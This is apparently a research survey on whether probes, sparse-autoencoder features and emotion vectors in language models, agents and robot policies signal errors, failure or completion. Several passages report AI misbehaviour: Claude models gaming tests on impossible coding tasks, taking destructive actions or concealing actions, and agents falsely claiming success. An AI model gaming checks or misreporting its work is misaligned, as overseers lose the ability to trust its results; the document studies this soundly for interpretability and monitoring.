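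Failure prediction transferred much less well from mathematics to science questions in Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their probe uses the activations at the end of a chain of thought to predict whether its answer is wrong. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 on mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-3B. Probes trained on mathematics scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

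Much of the 0.95 probably reflects how hard each problem is. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, the probe's scores differed by a Cohen's d of 0.55 for this model, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The comparison used only 18 problems, but if it is roughly right, much of what failed to transfer may have been information about difficult mathematics rather than about errors.

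Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found that probes transferred well between two tasks in only one direction. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and to MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and asked it whether each answer was correct. A probe at the line break after the answer, before the question about correctness, predicted what the model would say. A probe trained on MNLI scored 0.934 on trivia, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on trivia. A probe trained on trivia scored only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for a probe trained on MNLI. They suggest that the MNLI probe picked up a general signal, while the trivia probe relied on information specific to trivia.

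| Detector | What it detects | AUROC on the same task | AUROC on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A wrong step | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas, Llama | A state that gives the right answer | 0.84 | 0.65 (different type) |
| Yuan and colleagues | A chain that ends in a wrong answer | 0.95 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Kumaran and colleagues, MNLI to trivia | An answer the model will reject | 0.99 | 0.93 |
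| Kumaran and colleagues, trivia to MNLI | An answer the model will reject | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Kumaran and colleagues also have some causal evidence. After they corrupted the activations at the answer, the model could hardly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of this ability. Ablating the line break in an otherwise intact run had no effect, which suggests that the model also holds the same information elsewhere. However, their probe predicts the model's judgment of its own answer, which is often wrong. Gemma judged 68% of its incorrect trivia answers to be correct.

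*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) makes the strongest case for a general signal. Its detector combines the changes in activations from layer to layer with a rough record of where they lie. After training on one multiple-choice benchmark, the detector picked the right answer to questions from other benchmarks 67% to 75% of the time, depending on the training set, compared with 46% to 64% for a linear probe. It compares answers to the same question, so it can't succeed merely by recognising hard questions.

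The same detector also distinguished true statements from versions with one fact changed, although it had been trained only on reasoning benchmarks. But on all three of these datasets, choosing the statement to which the language model assigned the highest probability worked better. The detector may therefore be responding partly to plausibility rather than correctness. Because it reads many layers and tokens at once, its success also doesn't imply that a single dictionary feature contains the shared information.

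### Noticing a mistake without predicting the outcome

A signal that recognizes many kinds of error can still be useless for predicting failure. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models chains of arithmetic questions with an earlier answer replaced by a wrong one. The wrong answers came from five kinds of mistake, such as being off by one, using the wrong operation or confusing hours with minutes. Linear probes distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, and still scored above 0.91 on a kind of mistake absent from their training data. The off-by-one errors are the most convincing case, because 43 looks as plausible as 42 unless one knows the sum.

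Goel and colleagues used the same probes to predict whether the planted mistake would make the final answer wrong, and the probes scored 0.47 to 0.53. These scores are imprecise because the sample was small. The reported percentages imply about 86 problems per condition, and the models solved at most 31% of them without the mistake, so each model had at most 27 correct answers that the mistake could make wrong. A strong predictor would probably still have been detectable.

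Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found a similar split within a single task. They trained a very small model (3 million parameters) on a puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can go back when it gets stuck. At each point, they asked whether the target was still reachable without going back, and whether the final answer would be right. The two answers can differ because a model in a dead end may go back and succeed.

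Linear probes could predict the final outcome with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the solution. But the directions for "this path is a dead end" and "this attempt will fail" were only partly aligned. Their cosine similarity was highest in the attention heads, and even there it was around 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction). If these two signals are partly separate in one small puzzle, a single signal for all reasoning errors seems unlikely.

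Steering along these directions didn't help the model. In the most successful setting shown for attention heads, it fixed 5 of 256 answers and broke 3, and in another it fixed 3 and broke 7. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that removing their error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, and the steering results support this. Their patching experiment is weaker evidence, because blending in activations from a correct solution made the output incoherent, which doesn't show whether the error signal matters.

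### How models check their work

Mechanisms for checking answers may be narrower than a model's outputs suggest. According to *The Validation Gap* (2025), small models can compute a sum correctly and still miss a mistake in a written solution to it. To detect errors, they rely partly on "consistency heads", attention heads that respond to whether the digits of a calculated result match those of the final answer. If a solution contains "5 + 3 = 9" and then gives 9 as the answer, these heads detect no mismatch. Patching a few of them made four models better at catching such errors. A mechanism like this is useful whenever a number appears twice, but it cannot find a flaw in an argument that has no numbers to compare.

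Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied a model trained on CountDown, another puzzle about reaching a target number. They found weights in its MLP blocks that promote words such as "success" and "incorrect", and they could stop the model from verifying its answers by disabling as few as three attention heads. Similar components exist in the base model and in a general reasoning model from DeepSeek. This is good evidence that one model needs a small, identifiable mechanism to check its work. But checking a CountDown answer means comparing a result with a target, so the same components might not help check a proof. The search also ends when the model finds a correct answer, which makes it hard to distinguish a signal that the answer is right from a signal that the task is finished.

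Training may strengthen such signals. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that probes predict correctness better in a model trained on long chains of thought than in a counterpart without that training.

Features for backtracking are less like an error signal, since a model can go back from a correct step or carry on after a wrong one. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) identifies SAE features tied to particular reasoning strategies and repeatedly adds their directions while the model writes. A feature can control a strategy without representing whether the strategy is needed. Strengthening supposed reasoning features also doesn't reliably improve results. When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with the top three such features, none raised accuracy on competition mathematics or difficult science questions, and one lowered the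 science score from 37.9% to 13.6%.

### How large could a shared part be?

A detector trained on some tasks should work almost as well on new ones if all errors share one signal, and no better than chance if the signals are entirely separate. Most results fall in between, which suggests separate signals that partly overlap.

A simple model gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose that in task t, the average activations for right and wrong cases differ by a vector

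mₜ = s + uₜ

where s is the same in every task and uₜ is specific to one. Let s and all the uₜ be perpendicular to one another, let every mₜ have the same length, and let the noise be equal in all directions. A probe trained on task A points along m_A. On task A, it separates the two groups by d = ‖m‖. On task B, it benefits only from the shared part, so d = ‖s‖²/‖m‖. Dividing the second value by the first gives

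shared fraction = ‖s‖² / ‖m‖²

For the Llama probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas, an AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to a d of 1.41, and the AUROC of 0.65 across task types corresponds to a d of 0.54. The shared fraction is therefore about 0.39 across types, and about 0.56 between tasks of the same type. For the mathematics probe of Yuan and colleagues, it is only about 0.07. These figures are rough because real activations violate these assumptions, but they show how much the answer depends on what the probe was trained to find.

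The shared part may also come from the mechanisms that carry out the reasoning rather than from a representation of error. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that models use a common set of neurons for arithmetic in symbols, words and code. When a model got a calculation wrong in symbols, copying the activations of about 50 of these neurons per layer from a matched run in words or code corrected over 97% of the addition and subtraction errors. Random neurons corrected almost none. The copied activations probably contain the right result, so these neurons are a shared mechanism for doing arithmetic, which can fail in one format and work in another, rather than for detecting errors.

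On balance, the evidence that different kinds of reasoning share part of an error signal is stronger for error recognition than for failure prediction. Error recognition transferred to unseen kinds of arithmetic mistake and to unseen multiple-choice benchmarks, both in comparisons that held the question fixed. In the main attempt to transfer a failure predictor from mathematics to science questions, the predictor performed near chance.

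None of these experiments looked for a single dictionary feature that responds to errors in several kinds of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues have published the labelled steps and transcoders needed for such a search. One could rank the features separately for logic, arithmetic and word problems, then ablate any that rank highly in all three. The ablation would be essential, because features shared between settings may not have a large causal effect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the SAE features a model uses when it answers directly with those it uses after a chain of thought. A high overlap between the two made a large causal effect only 8% more likely than usual.

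## Do features track success, failure or completion in language-model agents?

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code, reads the result and decides what to do next. A failure signal could be more useful to an agent than to a model that answers a single question, because an agent that detects a problem early can still try another approach.

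Two studies from 2026 apply SAEs to agents, but neither compares a model's own features during successful and failed attempts. One steers an agent without checking whether it completes its tasks, and the other uses a separate model's features to describe what an agent wrote. More direct evidence about failure comes from probes of raw activations and from directions for emotions such as desperation.

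### Steering an agent to act instead of asking

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained nine SAEs on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active on any token. Yap wanted to control five agent traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. Persistence is the most relevant to failure, since Yap defined it as retrying, varying the strategy and being slow to hand a problem back.

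Yap generated 1,520 pairs of prompts about coding, research, communication and data analysis. One prompt in each pair should bring out a trait and the other should suppress it. For each trait, Yap picked the SAE whose features differed most consistently between the two kinds of prompt, then trained a linear probe on those features to tell the prompts apart. The probe gives feature j a weight wⱼ, and the weighted sum of the decoder directions is the steering vector:

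v = Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼ

Yap added α·v to the residual stream while the agent worked, usually with α between 1 and 3. Each vector combines many features. In the autonomy vector, 48 features account for half of the squared length and 315 account for 95%.

Yap ran 50 scenarios without steering and under 35 steering conditions, for a total of 1,800 rollouts (complete attempts). The agent had up to five turns and could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. The tools were simulated and returned canned responses. Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user, and in 38% of scenarios it called no tool at all.

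At α = 2, the autonomy vector cut questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10 (Cohen's d = 1.01, 95% CI 0.60 to 1.43). Almost half of the steered agent's calls ran code, which the unsteered agent never did. At α = 5, the agent made no tool calls.

Every measure in the study counts tool calls or turns. None scores whether the agent completed its task, so these numbers don't show that the agent got more done. For example, the study measures persistence by the number of turns, so an agent that runs the same broken command five times scores as high as one that solves the problem in five turns.

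The best setting for each vector gave these results:

| Vector | Fit of the probe (R²) | Change in questions to the user (d) | Change in other tool calls (d) | Scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.865 | −0.87 | +1.04 | 36% |
| Deference | 0.737 | −0.58 | +0.80 | 46% |
| Tool use | 0.792 | −0.60 | +0.39 | 26% |
| Persistence | 0.561 | −0.45 | +0.28 | 40% |
| Risk-taking | 0.795 | −0.51 | 0.00 | 70% |

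### One axis, or a habit that breaks easily?

Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly shift the agent's behaviour along a single axis, from asking the user to acting alone. The autonomy, deference and tool-use vectors all made the agent ask less and do more, even though the five vectors are almost perpendicular to one another in activation space (the largest cosine similarity between any two is 0.086).

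The persistence vector failed. Its probe had the weakest fit, and even at its best setting the drop in questions was not significant (p = 0.056, before correction for the 35 conditions). At α = 2, it reduced the number of turns (d = −0.52), which is the opposite of persistence. The deference vector also had the opposite of its intended effect, making the agent less likely to ask.

For persistence and risk-taking, the evidence for a shared axis is weak because of how Yap measured autonomy. Yap counted a scenario as autonomous if the agent asked no question, so an agent that did nothing counted as fully autonomous. These two vectors had the largest effects on autonomy of all five (d = 1.29 each) but did not significantly increase other tool calls, so they may only have made the agent say less.

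It is also possible that asking is fragile and any large change to the activations disrupts it. The tool-use vector at α = 3 was 12.8 times the typical size of the activations it modified. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that random vectors of that size can suppress refusals, but Yap reports no comparison with random vectors.

The most important result for failure signals is Yap's comparison of two probes, one for risk-taking and one for tool use. Both use the same SAE at the same layer and fit almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792, respectively), but their directions are nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.017). The tool-use vector made the agent use more tools, while the risk vector only suppressed its behaviour. Yap concludes that a direction can predict a trait well without helping to cause it.

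That conclusion is probably right, but this is not a clean example of it. The probes learned to distinguish two kinds of prompt, so R² measures how well they recognise a prompt that invites boldness, not how well they predict a bold action. The difference in steering is also uncertain. With 50 scenarios per condition, a d of 0.39 has a margin of error of about 0.4, and elsewhere the paper reports a d of 0.26 for the risk vector on the same measure, rather than zero.

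Yap also found that steering worked when applied to the tokens the model was reading (d = 0.61 at α = 2) but had no effect when applied only to the tokens it was writing (d = 0.02). Yap infers that the model decides whether to ask or act while it reads the prompt. The amount of steering could also explain part of the difference, since a model usually reads many more tokens than it writes before its first tool call.

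### What the features of a transcript can show

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B by reinforcement learning, mostly rewarding territory gained, with a small reward for each message sent. One training run kept improving and another plateaued. They analysed about 1,800 games, half from each run.

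Yan and colleagues fed the transcripts to a different model from the agent, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and recorded its features using a public SAE from the Gemma Scope 2 collection with about 262,000 features. These features describe the text of the game, not the internal state of the agent that wrote it. If Qwen's activations encoded that a campaign was failing while it wrote confident orders, Gemma's features could not reveal this. If Qwen wrote "Wait, that order is illegal", a Gemma feature might fire just as it would for the same words in a novel. The method can therefore find features in Gemma that detect errors in the transcripts, but not features in Qwen that predict failure.

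For each game, the researchers kept only the features active on the agent's own words and recorded whether each one fired, along with its maximum, mean and total activation. They ranked the features by their correlation with a target, usually the training batch, and had a language model label the top features and group similar ones into "meta-features". One meta-feature covers references to Napoleon, empire and royal titles. The agent, which played France, talked increasingly like an emperor as training went on.

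To test the descriptions, Yan and colleagues showed three language models two short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which came later. They repeated the question with a description of what changes during training. The description significantly improved the answers for 26 of 29 meta-features, 9 of 20 single features, and 3 of 14 descriptions that a language model had written from summaries of the games. The largest gain, 53 percentage points, came from the study's closest meta-feature to error recognition, which describes self-correction in mid-thought, such as "Wait—".

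In these tests, the researchers took one excerpt from a place where the feature fired and picked the other at random, so the 53-point gain doesn't measure how much self-correction changed. A judge who knows that self-correction "increases" will choose the excerpt that contains it, and will be right even if the behaviour is equally common early and late. When the researchers picked both excerpts at random, the average gain for features was 7 points, compared with 8 before. The features therefore carry some information about the stage of training, but much less than the largest gains suggest.

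People found the descriptions harder to use. In a study with 32 volunteers, a description of tool and environment errors, which supposedly become rarer with training, lowered accuracy by 23 points, though the study collected only about 15 responses per description.

Yan and colleagues also ranked features by the reward each game earned, and about the same share of the resulting descriptions passed the test. But reward rises over a successful training run, so any habit the agent picks up along the way will correlate with reward. The imperial style could look like a success feature for this reason alone. Comparing high- and low-reward games from the same batch would remove this confound.

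The comparison between the successful and failed runs is more informative. A probe on 20 features distinguished games from the two runs with an AUROC of at least 0.8 from batch 6, although the rewards did not separate until batch 9. One feature accounted for most of the probe's performance. It fires when the agent correctly uses the tool that ends a phase of the game, which the agent learned to do only in the successful run.

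This is a useful early warning about training, but the feature marks a skill that one run lacked and doesn't show whether a particular game is going well. Any two training runs diverge over time, so the researchers would need several successful and several failed runs to show that the feature separates success from failure. A simple text search for correct uses of the tool might have given this warning just as early.

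To test whether the descriptions were useful, Yan and colleagues put ten of them into the prompt of an untrained agent, which raised its average score from 38.2 to 43.7. They report t = 2.91 and p = 0.006 for ten games with the advice and ten without. If the published spreads are standard deviations, ten games per group give a t of about 2.1 and a p of about 0.06, while a t of 2.91 would fit twenty games per group. The experiment tests the descriptions only as advice, so it doesn't show whether any feature causes success. Yan and colleagues say that causal relationships are largely untested.

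### Predicting that a particular attempt will fail

Probes of an agent's own activations come closer to predicting failure. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents based on Llama-2-7B in two text-based simulations: AlfWorld, which sets household tasks, and ScienceWorld. In one AlfWorld example, the agent has to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It sensibly starts by searching the shelves, but then invents a drawer that doesn't exist and fails.

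The final outcome doesn't show where an attempt like this went wrong, so Kaur and colleagues scored every step. From each step, they let the agent play on several times and used the results to estimate how promising its position was. They then labelled the step with conformal prediction, a method that compares a new case with a set of known ones. If n known cases are available and k of them look at least as unusual as the new one, then

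p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If 2 of 99 known successful steps have scores at least as unusual as the new step's, p is 0.03, so the new step would not count as successful at a threshold of 0.05. The threshold also limits how often the method wrongly rejects a successful step.

Linear probes on the activations separated successful from failing steps with high accuracy across layers and time steps, and on tasks unlike those in the training data. Pushing the activations towards success also improved the agent's results in preliminary tests. This is direct evidence that an agent's activations carry information about how its attempt is going. However, the probes don't use dictionary features, and a probe can do well simply by recognising which tasks are hard.

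Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how large the effect of difficulty can be. One of their examples uses two bugs in the web framework Django, which the same agent tried to fix ten times each. It fixed one bug nine times and the other only once. Suppose a detector gives every attempt at the easy bug a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard bug a risk of 0.9, without looking at the attempts. There are 10 failures and 10 successes, which make 100 pairs:

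| Pair | Number of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the hard bug, success on the easy one | 81 | 81 |
| Both attempts on the same bug (tied) | 18 | 9 |
| Failure on the easy bug, success on the hard one | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC is 90/100 = 0.90, but the detector can't separate good attempts from bad ones on either bug. In the large collections of agent runs the researchers studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute a typical AUROC combine runs from different tasks or different models. A detector given only each model's failure rate on each task scored up to 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 within a task.

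They then held the model and task fixed and tested detectors early in each run, including text-based monitors and probes on the hidden states of two models that had each attempted 500 tasks ten times. The early monitors had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. Prediction improved later in the run and was better for weaker agents. They estimated that stopping bad runs early saves resources only if the AUROC within a task reaches about 0.84 to 0.93.

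These results seriously weaken claims that agents represent their coming failure from the start. But they don't rule out a failure signal, because there may be nothing to detect early in a run. An agent that makes its fatal mistake at step 30 may be doing well at step 5. The step-by-step labels of Kaur and colleagues therefore suit this situation better than labels based on the final outcome. Combining them with comparisons within a single task would be a stronger test than either study offers.

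### What happens inside Claude when it keeps failing

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, examines repeated failure in more detail. The researchers tracked emotion vectors, which are directions in the model's activations for concepts such as "desperate" or "satisfied". They derived these vectors from stories in which a character feels the emotion, not from a sparse dictionary.

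In one transcript, Claude had to prove an algebraic inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" vector rose steadily as Claude's attempts failed and it wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck". The vector fell when Claude settled on a trivial special case, setting the free variables to zero. Claude reworked this approach 56 times, and the vector spiked again when Claude briefly doubted the approach. Near the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as Claude confidently presented a final proof, which was wrong.

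In another transcript, Claude needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. Claude tried 847 times, with increasingly unusual workarounds. "Frustrated" peaked during the first dozen or so failures, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose while Claude drafted its apology.

The system card also describes "answer thrashing", in which the model tries to write one word, produces another, notices, and fails again. Anthropic estimates that this happens in about 0.01% of training transcripts. On average across 40 cases, the activation of vectors such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose sharply at the first wrong word, stayed high, and returned to normal when the model recovered. This looks like a response to the model's own mistakes, and the average is better evidence than a single transcript.

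Still, the vectors may partly reflect the wording of the text. In the broken-tool transcript, Claude wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate", which would probably activate a "desperate" vector whoever had written them. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that simple word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers whatever its context, reproduce much of the evidence that emotions can be decoded from a model. They do so even for stories that avoid naming the emotion, because the other words in the story indicate it. A useful comparison would be long, difficult attempts that contain similar language but end in success.

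The proof transcript also suggests that "desperate" doesn't track failure. The vector's activation fell when Claude chose the trivial case, even though Claude was no closer to proving the inequality. A signal that predicted failure should have stayed high. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes that such vectors track the model's situation, such as running out of options or finding a way forward. On this reading, "desperate" falls as soon as any way forward appears, whether or not it leads to a correct result.

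Steering experiments on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, show that these directions can affect behaviour. Researchers gave it coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one example, described by the news site The Decoder, Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an unrealistically short time. Activation of the "desperate" direction rose with each failure, until the model noticed a mathematical property that all the test cases shared and used it to pass the tests without solving the general problem. The model cheated more often when researchers strengthened "desperate" and less often when they strengthened "calm".

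According to Peiris, the text showed no visible signs of desperation when the model cheated under "desperate" steering, whereas steering away from "calm" produced both cheating and agitated outbursts in capital letters. Peiris takes this as evidence that the situation, not an emotion, drives the behaviour. But that doesn't follow, because an internal state could change what a model does without changing its tone. The steering results don't establish that an emotion drives the behaviour either, since they show that a direction affects behaviour but not what the direction represents.

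In a different set of agentic tasks, steering Claude Mythos Preview towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering it towards negative emotions made them less common. Negative emotions therefore don't always lead to bad behaviour, and a monitor that relied on desperation alone to detect misbehaviour would miss some of it.

Anthropic used SAE features to study other episodes in the same system card, including ones in which the model concealed its actions, but it reports only emotion vectors for the episodes of repeated failure. Peiris suggests running the SAE on those transcripts to see whether any features rise before the "desperate" vector does. This would be the most direct search so far for a failure feature in an agent's own activations, and Anthropic already has the tools and the transcripts.

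### Finished, or finished correctly?

Very little published work looks for dictionary features that mark a task as finished. The nearest example is the Diplomacy feature for ending a phase, but it belongs to the reader model, and ending a phase is a routine step repeated many times in a game. Claude's "satisfied" vector is closer to a completion signal in the model itself. It rose as Claude presented a wrong proof, so it seems to mark finished work rather than correct work, although the evidence is a single transcript.

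Research on when models stop reasoning offers some indirect evidence. Reasoning models write a special marker to end their chain of thought before they answer. *ThinkBrake* (2025) describes a method that compares the probability of this marker with that of the likeliest next token at the end of each sentence:

margin = log p(likeliest token) − log p(end marker)

If the most likely token has a probability of 0.5 and the marker has a probability of 0.4, the margin is 0.22. If the marker's probability is 0.01 instead, the margin is 3.9. The method ends the reasoning when the margin becomes small, on the theory that the margin narrows once useful reasoning is over. A small margin is a readable sign that the model is ready to stop, but it is calculated from the output probabilities, so it doesn't identify what inside the model produces it.

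Inserting the marker doesn't reliably put the model into a finished state. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) reports that models often keep reasoning after a forced marker, correct themselves, and write a second marker of their own. Increasing the model's attention to the forced marker led the model to write fewer second markers and shorter answers, especially when it had continued reasoning. So attention to the marker helps cause the switch from reasoning to answering. However, the experiment changes attention to a token and doesn't isolate a feature for "done".

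Studies of agents' behaviour show that agents often finish a task without reporting it, or report finishing a task when they haven't. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), agents had to carry out tasks in a simulated world and then report that they were done. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only 4 episodes. Agents also sometimes reported success when they had made no progress at all. They may have misjudged their situation, or they may report success as a default way to end the episode.

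Agents also often make the opposite mistake of claiming success when they have failed. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested three agents that write code to control a robot arm and call a "done" function when they think they have finished or can't continue. The agents claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts.

Episodes like these would make a good test set for completion features. A feature for reaching the goal should be active in the 201 episodes that InternVL completed without reporting, and inactive when an agent claims success after doing nothing. A feature for deciding to stop should show the reverse pattern. Steering could then test whether raising the goal feature makes an agent report at the right time, and whether raising the stopping feature only makes it quit early.

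### How general are these signals?

No study has shown that a dictionary feature for success, failure or completion generalises in any of the three senses in an agent's own activations. Yap's vectors come from an SAE on the agent itself, and Yap built and tested them on four kinds of task, but they control whether the agent acts or asks. The published results also aren't broken down by kind of task. The Diplomacy features come from a single game.

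There is more evidence of generality for other kinds of direction. Kaur and colleagues' probes for success worked on tasks outside their training data, which is some evidence of generality across tasks, although the doubt about difficulty still applies. Claude's "desperate" vector was active during a mathematical proof, a broken command line and impossible coding problems. This evidence of generality across kinds of task is tentative, because the cases involve two different Claude models and much of the evidence comes from selected transcripts. The vector also seems to represent having no way forward more than expecting to fail.

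No one has tested whether these features generalize across environments. The feedback comes from different sources in the proof and broken-tool cases, but it reaches the model as text in both. A stronger test would take a direction found in one setting, such as a code repository, and apply it unchanged to an agent that works from images of a web page. Each setting would include successful and failed attempts at the same tasks.

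## What do the features of robot-control models say about success and failure?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot controller, usually built on a language model. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put both moka pots on the stove", outputs the robot's next movement or a short series of movements, then repeats with new images.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are well suited to studying success and failure because each rollout has a clear outcome, and researchers can edit a feature while the robot acts and see the effect. Robots also get their feedback mainly from images, so a feature that responds to words like "error" and "sorry" can't be mistaken for one that tracks failure, as it can in language models.

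A feature may predict success or failure only by coincidence, and this is likely in two cases. If a robot nearly always fails at one task, any feature that responds to that task's scene will predict failure. If a feature fires when the gripper is carrying an object, it will predict success, because rollouts that reach this phase usually finish. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) calls a robot feature memorised if it responds to particular episodes or objects, reactive if it tracks the current state or phase across many episodes, and predictive if it carries information about later states or actions. A predictive feature in this sense needn't predict success, since a policy can represent its next movement accurately and still fail.

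### How early can one read the outcome?

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 rollouts of OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model attempted each of ten simulated household tasks from 50 starting positions and succeeded in 51.6% of rollouts. A rollout counted as a failure if the robot had not finished the task after 520 steps.

They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the activations of the model's first layer, averaged over the image tokens. For each time step, they trained a linear classifier to predict the final outcome from the features' average activation over the previous 40 steps. On 95 held-out rollouts, the AUROC was 0.68 during the first 80 steps and 0.75 between steps 240 and 319. Over all frames it was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the raw activations. The overall figures probably overstate how well both predictors work,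 because successful rollouts end early and almost every late frame comes from a failure.

The paper doesn't compare these scores with predictions based on the task alone, but the published success rates make the comparison possible. They range from 12% for putting two moka pots on the stove to 80% for placing a book in a caddy. A predictor that used only each task's average failure rate, like the detector in the example of the two Django bugs, would have an AUROC of 0.70 across the 500 rollouts.

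So the early score of 0.68 is no better than predicting from the task alone. The task is also easy to recognise from first-layer image activations, since the scenes contain different objects. The later score of 0.75 suggests that the predictor uses some information about progress, although the mix of tasks still running has changed by then. The held-out rollouts came from the same ten tasks as the training data, so the study doesn't test whether the predictor works on new tasks.

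Rogers and colleagues also tested whether a warning would come early enough to be useful. They restored saved states of the simulator and let the policy continue four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the first tested state from which all four continuations failed, as long as all four also failed from every later tested state. This is a rough measure, because a state with a 25% chance of success produces four failures 32% of the time. Before that point, the SAE predictor had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% CI 0.62 to 0.79), which is again about what a predictor would get from knowing only the task.

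With a strict alarm threshold, the predictor flagged 33% of failures before the point of no return, usually about 70 steps before it, and raised false alarms in 14% of successful rollouts. With a lenient threshold, it flagged 88% of failures in time but raised false alarms in 64% of successful rollouts.

### Failure features, or features of hard tasks?

Rogers and colleagues looked for individual features by taking, for each one, the 30 rollouts in which its 40-step average peaked highest and counting how many succeeded. A vision-language model then described what the robot was doing when the strongest features became more active.

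| Feature | Outcome of its top 30 rollouts | Tasks among them | What the robot was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 29 failed | 4 | Mostly stalled at or approaching a moka pot |
| 35, 467, 850 | 29 failed (each) | 1 | Moving into the workspace, or near a pot it had not moved |
| 685 | 28 failed | 5 | Not described |
| 1578 | 28 succeeded | 3 | Carrying an object to the basket |
| 132, 748 | 27 succeeded (each) | 1 | Placing or carrying the book |
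| 1671 | 26 succeeded | 2 | Putting a can in the basket |
| 1528 | 26 succeeded | 1 | Not described |

Features 35, 467 and 850 probably have little to do with failure. Their top rollouts all come from the task with two moka pots, which OpenVLA fails 88% of the time. If a feature responded only to this task and ranked the task's rollouts at random, at least 29 of its top 30 would be failures about 3% of the time. With 2,048 features to choose from, a few such results are unsurprising. The same calculation for the two book features gives about 4%.

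Feature 480 is a better candidate because its top rollouts span four tasks. In the failed moka pot rollouts where it is strongest, its activation rises sharply and stays high while the robot is nearly stationary beside the pot. But in a microwave task, it is active while the robot holds a mug near the open door, which the vision-language model classed as ordinary progress. The scoring method also favours features that respond to being stuck, since failed rollouts last longer and give a feature more chances to reach a high average. Feature 480 may therefore detect that a robot has already stalled rather than predict a stall.

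The success features seem to mark phases of the task. The vision-language model classed the descriptions of all six success features, and of three of the six failure features, as ordinary task progress. Feature 132, which rises as the robot releases the book into the caddy, is close to a completion signal, but only for one task. Rogers and colleagues did not steer or ablate any of the features, and describe them as markers of outcomes rather than causes.

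### A failure detector made of named features

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a detector called MIND that identifies failures using features for concepts other than failure. They first list concepts such as "bowl grasped", "gripper near bowl" and "arm about to move down". A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature fires, and the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true. The name must then pass the same test on new episodes.

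At each step, the detector records whether each named feature is on, how much of the time it was on in three recent windows, and how often it has switched on and off. A linear classifier usually turns these numbers into a failure score. For example, if "gripper about to close" comes on while "gripper near bowl" is off, the detector can report that the policy was about to close the gripper too early.

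The classifier in this scheme can infer failure from a missing grasp or an arm that keeps changing direction, so no feature has to represent failure itself. Its training labels also depend on the phase of the task. They mark a failed attempt as failing from the last time the robot drops the object, or from the time by which 90% of successful attempts had reached the first phase that the failed attempt never reaches, whichever comes first. The classifier therefore learns partly to detect that the robot is behind schedule.

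Ahmed and colleagues compared it with a detector that reads the full activations:

| Policy and tasks | AUROC, full activations | AUROC, named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
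| π0.5 on a real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 |
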